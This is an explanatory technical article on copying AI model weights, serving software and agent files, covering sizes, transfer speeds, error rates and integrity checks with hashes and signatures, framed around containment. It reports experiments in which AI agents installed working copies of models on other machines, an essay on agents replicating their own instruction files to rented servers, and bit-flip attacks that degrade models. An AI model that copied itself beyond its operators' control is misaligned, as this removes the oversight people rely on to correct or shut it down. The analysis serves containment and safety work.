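# Copying AI model weights and code: accuracy, speed and containment

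## What is copied when an AI system is copied

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of files, which a computer can copy like any others. Companies do this routinely because serving a popular model to millions of people takes many groups of machines, and each group needs its own copy. Copying becomes a safety problem when the model is dangerous or someone has altered it to be. A thief who has a copy still has it after the owner shuts down the original. In controlled experiments, AI agents have also installed working copies of models on other machines without human help. Whether anyone could contain such copies depends a good deal on file sizes, error rates and network speeds.

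### Weights as files

The largest files hold the *weights*, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine what the model computes from a given input. Engineers also call them parameters, and a big model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The size of the files follows almost directly from how many there are and how much space each one takes:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

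A bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, or a thousand gigabytes (GB). So a model with a trillion parameters takes 2 TB if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Reducing the number of bits per parameter, called *quantization*, shrinks the file and slightly changes the model.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula suggests. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights, which should take up 1.4 TB. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the actual download as 1.56 TB, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, measured the 96 weight files at 1,560.94 GB. Runpod's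 *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod* explains the difference. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network made up largely of parallel blocks, the experts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. Moonshot stored the experts at 4 bits per parameter and most of the rest at 16, and the 4-bit numbers also need scaling factors stored beside them. The average is about 4.49 bits per parameter.

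DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, has a similar gap. Its 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 800 GB at 4 bits each, but Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) gives its size as 865 GB. The model is larger because DeepSeek keeps most parameters outside the experts at 8 bits. The smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, takes 160 GB. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their flagship models, so the open models are only a rough guide to those.

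Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so confusing the two gives an answer that is off by a factor of eight. A connection of one gigabit per second (1 Gbps) carries a billion bits, or 125 million bytes, each second. Kimi K3 is about 12.5 trillion bits. At full speed, copying it would take almost three and a half hours at 1 Gbps, about two minutes at 100 Gbps, and two weeks over a slow home connection that uploads at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second. These are minimum times, since real transfers seldom use a connection's full speed.

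### The other parts of a working system

Weights can't be used on their own. A *tokenizer* converts text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input, and converts the model's output back into text. A configuration file records the shape of the network, such as how many layers it has. A chat template lays out a conversation in the format used in the model's training. These files are tiny compared with the weights. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish model files, a user's copy of Kimi K2.7 Code (an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters) has 64 weight files totaling about 595 GB. Its tokenizer takes 2.8 MB, the configuration file 5.42 kB and the chat template 2.39 kB. The two main program files that describe the network take 78.6 kB and 53 kB.

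The serving software is larger. It loads the weights onto GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and then answers requests. vLLM is a widely used free example. NVIDIA, the largest maker of such chips, offered a packaged version in July 2026 that was 9.38 to 9.69 GB compressed, depending on the type of processor. A reply on the vLLM forum, in *Current vLLM docker image size is 12.64Gb, how to reduce it?*, attributes the package's size mainly to bundled general-purpose AI libraries and support for several kinds of GPU.

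A model that only answers questions needs little besides its weights and the code that runs them. An agent also needs a *harness*, the program that lets a model run commands and use tools, a prompt that sets out its task and, often, notes saved from earlier work.

| Part | What it does | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine what the model computes | 160 GB (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) |
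| Serving software | Loads the weights and answers requests | 9 to 13 GB |
| Harness | Lets the model run commands and use tools | Roughly 30 MB of text for OpenClaw, at six characters a word |
| Tokenizer | Converts between text and numbers | A few MB |
| Configuration, chat template, model code | Describe the network and the form of its input | 5 to 150 kB |
| Prompt and personality files | Set out the agent's task and manner | About 50 kB |
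| Saved notes and history | Carry earlier work forward | Up to about 1 MB |

The size of a part is a poor guide to how hard it is to get. Anyone can download ten gigabytes of serving software, so a thief has no reason to steal it. For a closed model, the weights are the hard part to get, and the thief also needs the few small files that go with them. For an open-weight model, everything in the table is easy to get except what a particular user has added.

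*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "full inference stack" for the weights, serving software and harness together. The drivers, which connect the serving software to the chips, also belong in the stack, because a missing or outdated driver is enough to stop a model from running.

### Agents that fit in a few text files

OpenClaw is an open-source agent harness that became popular early in 2026. It contains no model. It sends each step of its work to a language model, usually one that a company runs on its own servers, and carries out the commands that come back. A handful of text files containing an agent's name, personality and instructions distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from the first months of 2026, puts these files at about 50 kB, one twenty-millionth of the 1 TB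 taken up by the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits. The essay estimates that even with a history and a to-do list, the text comes to 1 MB, which takes about a second to upload at 10 megabits per second.

The essay gives a harmless example in which a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent uses her account to set up the server, downloads the public OpenClaw software (about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words), copies its own personality files across and starts the new instance. The two agents then have the same instructions, although no model weights were copied.

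Such a copy is easy to make because it leaves out the model's weights, but it needs a server, access to someone else's model and, before long, money for both. The essay argues that current models are well able to carry out the technical steps but less certain to raise the money, since many attempts to have agents fund themselves fail, though some succeed. It rates these copies as less dangerous than a model that escapes with its own weights, but expects them sooner. The essay makes this case by argument, without experimental evidence, and acknowledges that nobody yet has a good analysis of how reliable these agents are over long tasks. The idea slightly predates OpenClaw. The essay credits RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute that had already included agents that reach their model only through a provider.

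### Three senses of "the same system"

People who say that a system has copied itself can mean quite different things.

An *exact copy* matches the original bit for bit, which anyone can check by comparing the files, without running the model. A *behavioural copy* responds enough like the original that a user or an examiner would not find a difference that matters. This is a looser standard, and whether a copy meets it depends on what is tested and how thoroughly. A *replicator* is a system that makes working copies of itself, which can in turn make more copies.

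In their experiments on self-copying, Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests. They separately reported whether that copy then made another, which was a stricter test.

If the original was a replicator, an exact copy of everything should qualify in all three senses when it has suitable hardware and the same access to money and networks, but most real cases are less clear-cut.

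Two companies that run identical copies of a model's weights under different serving software may end up with services that behave differently. Serving programs add up the same numbers in different orders, so the rounding differs in the last digits, which occasionally changes a word in the output. Missing features cause larger differences. According to the Kimi K2.7 Code model card on Hugging Face, chat about video currently works only through Moonshot's own service, not on third-party services that run the serving programs vLLM or SGLang. Kimi K3 needs its earlier reasoning returned to it at each turn of a conversation, so a program that passes back only the visible replies gives the model input unlike what it was trained on. One user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes K3 running under SGLang but failing under vLLM because of a memory bug on that type of chip.

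Changing the harness seems to make little difference, at least for K3. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with a different one. On an in-house coding test, it scored 72.9 with Moonshot's harness and 73.7 with Anthropic's. These results cover only two benchmarks and come from the developer, and similar averages can hide different results on single tasks. Still, the scores suggest that a thief who had K3's weights but not Moonshot's harness would lose very little.

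A quantized copy fails the first test because its bits differ from the original's. It is a *derivative*, a model made by deliberately altering another model's weights, and it may or may not be a good behavioural copy. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in NVIDIA's own 4-bit format and under a different name. The DeepSeek model, itself an update, has 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 GB of files, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). A defender who searched only for files identical to DeepSeek's would miss NVIDIA's version. But a model stored with few bits per parameter is not necessarily a derivative. Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit storage in mind, and Runpod notes that there is no 16-bit version to convert from, so the 4-bit file is the original.

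The oddest case is an agent whose text files are copied and run on another company's model. The switch is easy. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Pro GGUF*, a page of quantized copies, includes ready-made commands that set the model as OpenClaw's default. The 50 kB of text can be an exact copy while every decision now comes from different weights. Moonshot has tested four models from three companies on long office and engineering tasks, using the OpenClaw harness for each. The average pass rates were 42.9% for Kimi K2.6, 46.9% for Kimi K2.7 Code, 50.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So the agent would still work after a change of model, though somewhat better or worse than before. These tests measure only finished tasks, so they can't show whether the agent would keep the same character. Even if its behaviour were a doubtful copy, the agent could still replicate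 perfectly well, which matters more for containment.

An ordinary office computer with a big disk can store an exact copy of Kimi K3's weights but cannot run the model. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the easiest way to run K3 is on eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. The project's setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, adds that NVIDIA machines need a recent driver, or else a version of the software that the user builds for the older driver. A copy on an office computer can still lead to harm, because its holder can transfer it to a better machine at any time. Whether the holder can run it also depends partly on skill and money. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 GPUs, an older chip outside the official list, for $64 an hour, and the model was ready for requests eleven minutes after the software started.

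### Fidelity, speed and spread

*Fidelity* is how exact a copy is. *Speed* is how long one copy takes, which depends on the chosen endpoint, because the file transfer may finish well before a working model responds on the new machine. A *hop* is one completed copy from a machine to the next, ending with a working model. *Spread* is how the number of working copies grows, often measured by the *doubling time*, the time that number takes to double.

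The speed of a hop alone does not determine how fast an AI system spreads. Suppose a successful hop always takes one day. If only the original makes copies, one each day, there are 11 systems after ten days, counting the original. If every copy also makes one a day, there are 1,024. If every system tries once a day and half of the attempts fail, the expected number is about 58.

The accuracy of a copy depends partly on the number of *generations*, the copying steps between it and the first original. If only the original makes copies, every copy is one step away, and an error in one does not spread to the others. If the copies also make copies, most of the 1,024 systems are three to seven steps away, and one is ten steps away. An error made at an early step then passes to every system descended from the faulty copy, provided that copy still works.

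## How often copies contain errors, and what the errors do

A 1 TB weight file contains eight trillion bits. On the way from one computer's disk to another's, they pass through the memory and processors of both computers, two network cards and usually several switches, which forward data from one cable to the next. Some bits change along the way, but most of these errors never reach the copy because nearly every stage has a check that repairs the damage or makes the sender resend the data. The *raw* error rate (how often a bit changes) can therefore be fairly high while the *undetected* error rate (how often a change passes every check and ends up in the finished file) is close to zero.

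A model has so many weights that most undetected bit errors make no measurable difference, but a few can make it useless.

### From disk to disk

Disks store extra bits with each block of data and use them to repair small errors on reading. It is more worrying when a disk returns wrong data without reporting an error, for instance because it once wrote a block to the wrong place. Large storage systems guard against this with a *checksum*, a short number computed from the data and stored beside it. The system computes the number again when it reads the block, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong.

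*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarizes two older studies of how often data gets corrupted. In a six-month test in 2007, staff at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97,000 TB across 3,000 machines and found 128 MB of permanently corrupted data, in 500 errors on 100 machines. That is one error for every 194 TB, with about a quarter of a megabyte corrupted each time. Spread evenly, the errors would have affected about one 1 TB file in 190. But nearly 97% of the machines had no errors, so the risk to a file depended mostly on which machine held it.

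The storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and, in 2008, reported more than 400,000 checksum mismatches. Most of these count toward the raw error rate, because the system detected them. But about 30,000 got past the RAID controller, the component that spreads data over several disks, and were found only during "scrubbing", when the system reads all its stored data to check for mismatches. Without scrubbing, those errors would have remained in the data. Cheaper "nearline" drives corrupted data at ten times the rate of enterprise drives.

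The data go from the disk into memory. Servers normally use error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits with each small group of data bits. It can repair one flipped bit in a group, and can detect two but not repair them. Lecture slides by Herault cite a 2009 study of hundreds of thousands of memory modules in Google's data centers, in which about 8% of the modules had at least one error a year. The slides also cite a 2016 study that recorded thousands of memory faults on a supercomputer running with ECC switched off. Many of those faults flipped two bits at once. Many ordinary desktop computers have no ECC memory, so a flipped bit can end up in the copy uncorrected.

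The sending computer then splits the file into packets, each carrying up to 1,460 bytes on an ordinary network. The network card adds a 32-bit code, called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), to each packet, and the device at the other end of the cable discards any packet whose code doesn't match. About one in four billion randomly damaged packets gets past this check.

The CRC protects data on the cable very well, but only as far as the next switch. Switches recalculate the CRC before they send a packet on, as Jones (2015) explains in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail*. If a bit changes in a switch's memory before the recalculation, the new CRC matches the corrupted data. According to *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* (2015), a switch that routes packets can't keep the old CRC because it has to change the addresses and a counter in each packet.

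TCP, the protocol that most file transfers use, has a checksum that stays with the packet from sender to receiver. The sender treats the packet as a series of 16-bit numbers and adds them up, and the receiver repeats the sum to check it. Any single flipped bit changes the result. But two flips can cancel out if they hit the same position in two of the numbers and one turns a 0 into a 1 while the other turns a 1 into a 0. Swapping two of the numbers also leaves the sum unchanged. Random data match the checksum about once in 65,536 tries.

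### Bad packets in a terabyte

The best-known measurement of what gets past these checks dates from 2000, when Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge published *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree*. They studied two years of recorded Internet traffic and collected nearly 500,000 packets that failed a checksum even though they had arrived over links with a CRC. Depending on where they measured, between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum. They could attribute about half of the errors to causes ranging from faulty memory to bugs in networking software.

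Those packets did no harm, because the receivers threw them away. Stone and Partridge could only estimate how many bad packets receivers had accepted, because a bad packet that passes every check looks like any other. They calculated how often the kinds of damage in their collection would leave the sum unchanged by chance, and estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion was bad but accepted.

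A 1 TB file makes about 685 million packets (a trillion bytes divided by 1,460), so the expected number of bad packets in a copy is:

685 million × undetected rate per packet

If one packet in 16 million is bad, a copy of the 1 TB file would have about 43 bad packets. If one in 10 billion is bad, it would have 0.07, or about one bad packet in every 15 copies. For Kimi K3's 1.56 TB, the figures are 67 and 0.11. Far more packets would fail the checksum, and the sender would have to transmit them again. At the rates Stone and Partridge measured, this would happen to between 21,000 and 620,000 packets of the 1 TB file.

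Networks have improved since then. Jones, in *checksum failure is a kernel bug*, reports that on most days no machine in Twitter's fleet saw a packet with a bad TCP checksum. But when one switch failed, it corrupted about 10% of the packets that passed through it, and roughly 0.5% had two wrong bits. Jones concludes that the usual assumption of evenly spread errors is wrong.

So probably very few real copies have close to the average of 43 bad packets. Most have none, while one that goes through a failing switch could have thousands. If two bits flip at random places in a packet, they have a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the same position in their 16-bit numbers and then a 1 in 2 chance of flipping in opposite directions, so about one pair in 32 cancels out. On Jones's figures, a 1 TB copy through that switch would have about 107,000 undetected bad packets, or a tenth of that if his 0.5% refers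 only to the damaged packets. Someone would probably have noticed a problem, since the switch also made transfers much slower than normal.

At Twitter, some of the bad data got through and reached a cache, a store of recently used data. Because the bad data was stored there, the errors continued after engineers replaced the switch and stopped only when they emptied the cache. Jones at first suspected that some damaged packets had passed both checksums by chance. The engineers later found that a bug in the operating system had also contributed, so the case is weaker evidence against the TCP checksum than it first appeared.

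Encryption makes undetected transmission errors far less likely. Most downloads use HTTPS, which relies on a protocol called TLS. TLS sends data in records of up to about 16 kB and adds a tag to each, usually 128 bits long, that depends on every bit of the record and on a secret key. If anything has changed, the tag doesn't match and the receiver rejects the record. Random damage would get past a 128-bit tag roughly once in 10^38 times. A reader's comment under LWN's *Checksum offloads and protocol ossification* (2015) explains that the simple checksums let the network quietly resend damaged packets, while TLS provides the real guarantee that the data is intact.

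With TLS, the expected number of bad packets in the 1 TB copy is effectively zero, even at the pessimistic rate from 2000. The 43 bad packets that passed TCP's checksum would still interrupt the copy, because TCP has already accepted them and won't request them again. TLS closes the connection when a tag fails, so the copying program would have to reconnect and continue up to 43 times. This takes some time but doesn't put an error in the file. A plain TCP transfer has no such protection. *Ethernet Checksums Are Not Good Enough for Storage* lists only TLS and iSCSI, a protocol for reaching disks over a network, as having their own integrity checks.

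TLS detects only errors that occur between encryption on one machine and decryption on the other. If memory or a processor changes a bit before encryption, TLS will deliver the wrong bit without reporting an error. Checking the entire route requires comparing the whole file at both ends, usually with a cryptographic hash.

### Processors that miscalculate

All of these checks assume that the processors calculate correctly, but some don't. Engineers call it *silent data corruption* when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study from Amazon, error correction in on-chip memory and checks on the network leave other parts of the hardware unprotected.

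Facebook, now Meta, began to investigate the problem in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of the company's machines, which found hundreds of faulty processors. In one case, a program that decompressed files first checked that each file's size was greater than zero. On one machine, core 59 of the processor always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156, although it got 1.1^52 right. When the core wrongly gave a file's size as 0, the program treated the file as empty and never wrote it out, so files went missing from a database. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual. In copying, a missing file is much easier to notice than a file with one wrong bit.

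Google has found similar faults. According to a summary of *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), both companies were seeing a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip, and attributes the increase to the denser circuits of AI chips.

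Testing helps, but it takes a long time and doesn't find everything. Meta runs quick tests alongside normal work and longer ones when it takes machines out of service for maintenance, which covers its fleet every 45 to 60 days. Meta (2022) had earlier said that the quick tests could find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, while the longer tests might take six months to detect the same ones, and that only the longer tests could find the other 30%.

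None of these studies measured how many copied files had errors. That number cannot be inferred from the rate of one faulty device per thousand, because a faulty core may fail at a single operation, and only with certain inputs, while copying a file needs few kinds of operation.

Training is a much harder test of a chip and provides the best figures for GPUs. In 2024 Meta reported on the training of Llama 3, which ran on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 54 days with 419 unexpected interruptions. Lockwood's *silent data corruption* counts six silent corruptions among the problems Meta reported, which matches the 1.4% share given in *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). Google reported one "every week or two" on its own AI chips.

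The true rate was probably higher, because Meta could count only the corruptions that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for unnoticed corruptions at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The software, Aegis, repeats calculations that give suspicious results during training and compares the two answers bit by bit. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 corruptions on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, while slowing training by 0.86%. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. Thirteen of the corruptions came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

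None of the 18 came from communication between machines. Lei and colleagues suggest this is because network traffic goes through several layers of checks, while the circuits that do the arithmetic have fewer. This is reassuring about copying, which consists almost entirely of moving data. In one case, however, a number stored in memory came back with a single bit changed, and ECC reported no error.

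Zheng and colleagues, who also worked at ByteDance, examined 23 defective GPUs from its clusters and did not find memory to be the source. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before the GPUs went into use, and 40% appeared around a year after. The number of errors that ECC reported was unrelated to the silent errors. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated the task that had exposed the fault, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. In a smaller comparison by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of eight machines. Both studies come from one company, so other fleets may have different rates.

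Silent corruption also affects chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta lists it among the new faults the company encountered when it began training on AMD GPUs. The rate of training failures on those GPUs has more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with the new faults.

At ByteDance's rate of one silent corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours, errors would be very rare in the last step of copying a model, when it is loaded onto GPUs. Hyperstack's startup of Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs took eleven minutes, or about six GPU-hours. Even if loading were as demanding as training, a silent corruption would occur in about one such startup in 330,000. The same 32 GPUs would have to run for almost seven years to reach 1.9 million GPU-hours.

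A faulty GPU can also make a perfect copy give wrong answers, and running the model on a different machine fixes this. Errors during training, however, can become part of the finished weights, and every exact copy then contains them.

### What one wrong bit does to a weight

Computers store most model weights in a form of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give an exponent that sets the size of the number, and the rest give a fraction that fills in the detail:

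value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − offset)

Two 16-bit formats are common. The older one, float16, has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and an offset of 15. In bfloat16, which is now usual for training, there are 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and the offset is 127. A weight of 5/256, or 0.01953, is 1.25 × 2^−6 in both. Changing a single bit gives these values:

| Flipped bit | New value in float16 | New value in bfloat16 |
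|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01955 | 0.01965 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.00977 | 0.00977 |
| Sign bit | −0.01953 | −0.01953 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,280 | 6.6 × 10^36 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by less than 1%, which is smaller than the changes that quantization makes throughout a model. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent in float16 and 128 in bfloat16. In bfloat16, this can produce a weight as large as 6.6 × 10^36, which makes the other terms negligible in any sum that includes it.

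In weights between 1 and 2, however, the same flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern that the formats reserve for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an impossible calculation. (Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 in the 32-bit format produces a NaN, although *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result as about 3.1 × 10^38.) Any arithmetic with a NaN gives another NaN. Meta describes a single NaN spreading from one chip through a whole training cluster until the cluster stops.

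Experiments with deliberate errors mostly agree with the arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped bits in the calculations of language models as they processed a question. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, flipping the highest exponent bit in float16 reduced the accuracy of Phi, a small Microsoft model, to 62.79%. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%. With flips at any other position, accuracy was between 80.46% and 92.89%. Of the formats tested, bfloat16 recovered worst from errors, because its exponent covers a wide range, and quantized whole numbers recovered best.

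A weight stored as an 8-bit whole number has no exponent of its own, so a single bit flip can move it by at most half of the available range. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested the effect of many such errors on OPT-125M, a very small language model with 8-bit weights. Each of 500 trials flipped 0.03% of the bits in the model's main layers, or roughly 200,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 (5.2%) its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, which the paper counts as a catastrophic failure.

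The paper then replayed the errors from some of the failed trials one at a time and found single bit flips that could cause the collapse alone. If one flip caused the collapse in each of the 26 trials, about one flip in four million had that effect. The 43 bad packets in the earlier example would contain 86 flips if each had two, so they would almost certainly not make a model like this collapse. But OPT-125M is thousands of times smaller than current models, and this rate may not apply to them.

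The TCP checksum would catch almost every pair of bit flips that could make a 16-bit weight far too large. The danger would otherwise be greater with 16-bit weights, because one random flip in 16 hits the highest exponent bit. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a trained model. Two flips get past the checksum only if one turns a 0 into a 1 and the other turns a 1 into a 0 at the same position, and the highest exponent bit is rarely a 1. The pairs TCP misses would mostly change weights by modest amounts.

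Larger damage is easier to notice. The typical CERN error would overwrite about 130,000 16-bit weights. If random-looking data replaced them, about half of the new values would have the highest exponent bit set, and their layer would produce nonsense. But in a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, damage inside one expert would show only when the model used that expert, so a short test of a new copy could miss it.

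Flipping a single bit imitates a memory error well, but a faulty processor often produces other kinds of error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits, using more than three million hours of simulator time, and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the wrong results. Others had several wrong bits, or came out as zero, infinity or NaN. Lei and colleagues saw similar errors on a real GPU. They repeated one faulty calculation 920,000 times and got three kinds of wrong answer: almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

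In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real errors instead of imitating them. They trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors, and on healthy machines for comparison. In most cases the errors disturbed individual training steps only slightly, but the models could still end up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines. Some runs also had sudden jumps in training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Training can evidently tolerate many small errors, which also makes them hard to find.

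A few errors chosen by an attacker can damage a model that survives thousands of random ones, because random errors seldom hit the worst possible bit. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to do this on NVIDIA GPUs, in a type of memory called GDDR6, and the flips lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* targets bits in the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the part that decides which experts to use, so that the model never stops generating text. Rowhammer changes the weights in memory but not the file on disk, so reloading the model undoes the damage, and copies made from the file don't contain it.

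### What one wrong byte does to code

A small error is much more likely to break a program than a model, because a program usually depends on each instruction it executes, while a model's answer draws on a great many weights at once. In a Python file, one wrong letter can turn a valid name into one that doesn't exist, and the program stops when it reaches that line. In compiled code, a wrong byte can change one instruction into another or send the processor to the wrong place in memory. Some errors have no effect, since large programs contain a lot of code that a given user never runs.

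Two cases from Zheng and colleagues show the difference, although the errors were in data, not code. In one, a GPU miscalculated how many pieces of text should go to each expert, so the program tried to divide its data into parts of the wrong size and stopped with an error message. In the other, a wrong remainder from a division sent the program to a position outside a table, and it crashed. Both failures looked like software bugs. A mistake of the same size in an ordinary weight would probably have gone unnoticed.

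The files most sensitive to errors are much smaller than the weights. A configuration file, chat template and model code that total 150 kB fit into about 100 packets. At the pessimistic rate of one undetected error in 16 million packets, about one copy in 155,000 would have a bad packet in these files. The packaged serving software, at about 9.5 GB, would have a bad packet in roughly one copy in three, though possibly in a library that the model never uses.

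An error in the configuration file is usually obvious. If the number of layers is wrong, for example, it no longer matches the weight files and the model fails to load. A wrong entry in the tokenizer is harder to notice, because it may garble only a single rare word. A language model will normally understand a misspelled word in an agent's instructions, much as a person would. But if a server address or account number has a wrong digit, the agent will start normally and then fail when it tries to use that address or number.

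## How to check that a copy is exact

Engineers check that a copy is exact by comparing short fingerprints of the copy and the original. Each machine computes a fingerprint from its own file, so only a few dozen bytes have to cross the network. Comparing the files bit by bit would also show whether they match, but both files would have to be on one machine, which means copying the original again. Anyone who has the files can compare fingerprints, but someone who can only send questions to a model on another company's servers has to judge it by its answers, which is much harder.

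### Cryptographic hashes

The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*. The most widely used function for computing one, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. For example, the hash of the text "abc" starts with ba7816bf.

SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and keeps a running value of 256 bits. It mixes each block into that value in 64 rounds of adding, shifting and combining bits, and the value left after the last block is the hash. Each step builds on the one before, so changing any bit of the file alters everything that follows and, on average, changes half of the bits in the hash.

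If a copy's hash matches the original's, accidental errors are no longer a concern. A randomly damaged copy would match in only about one in 2^256 cases, or one in 10^77. If computers had made a billion damaged copies every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them matched would be less than 1 in 10^50.

Hashes also protect against deliberate changes, which a CRC does not. Anyone can alter a file and then adjust a few other bits until the CRC matches again. For SHA-256, nobody has published a method that does much better than trial and error. Matching a given file's hash would take about 2^256 tries, and finding any two files that share a hash would take about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38. Two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, are no longer safe against deliberate changes, because researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash.

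Whether comparing hashes detects an error depends on when each machine computes its hash. If the sender's memory corrupts the file before the sender hashes it, the hash will match the damaged version, so the publisher should compute the reference hash when it first saves the model. A receiver that hashes the data as they arrive checks the transfer but not what its disk stored. To check the stored copy, it has to read the file back and hash it. A faulty processor can also compute the wrong hash, but this almost always causes a false alarm, not a false match.

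Hashing is fast compared with most transfers. In speed tests, one core of a recent server processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions typically manages about 2 GB per second, and a core without them about 0.5 GB. The time for a 1 TB file is:

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

Hashing a 1 TB file takes a little over eight minutes on the faster core and 33 minutes on the slower one. Copying the file at 1 Gbps takes more than two hours, so the receiver can hash the data as it arrives. At 100 Gbps, the file arrives in 80 seconds, which is too fast for a single core to keep up. Kimi K3's weights come in 96 files, so several cores can hash different files at once. Disk speed is then the limit, and reading K3's 1.56 TB at 7 GB per second takes almost four minutes.

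### Finding the damaged part

If a 1 TB file has the wrong hash, the receiver knows that the file is damaged but not where. Sending the whole file again may not help. At the pessimistic error rate from 2000, each attempt over plain TCP would contain about 43 bad packets on average, and the chance of an attempt with none would be e^−43, or about 1 in 5 × 10^18.

A *Merkle tree* lets the receiver find a damaged chunk of a file without comparing every chunk's hash. The sender splits the file into chunks, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until a single hash, the root, remains. The receiver builds the same tree from its own copy. If the roots differ, it compares the two hashes below the root with the sender's, follows the one that doesn't match, and repeats this at each level until it reaches the damaged chunk. A 1 TB file split into 4 MB chunks has 250,000 chunks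 with 18 levels above them, so the search takes 18 steps.

Resending one 4 MB chunk takes about 0.03 seconds at 1 Gbps. If the 43 bad packets were all in different chunks, the sender would have to resend 172 MB, which takes 1.4 seconds. Those chunks fill about 118,000 packets, and at the same error rate there is a better than 99% chance that they all arrive intact the second time.

A plain list of chunk hashes, 8 MB in this example, would also locate the damage, but with the tree, a receiver needs to trust only the 32-byte root. It can then accept a chunk from anyone if the chunk comes with the 18 other hashes (576 bytes) needed to connect it to the root.

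Hugging Face lists a SHA-256 hash for each large file. Its newer storage system, Xet, also divides files into chunks of about 64 kB and hashes each chunk. Xet chooses the chunk boundaries based on the data, so inserting something in the middle of a file changes only the nearby chunks. A user who uploads an edited file therefore sends only the chunks that Xet doesn't already have.

### Who made the file

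A hash is useful only to someone who knows the correct value. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash shown beside it too. A *digital signature* guards against this. The publisher signs the model's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the file changes, the signature no longer matches, and nobody without the private key can make a valid new one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the aim as letting users confirm that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

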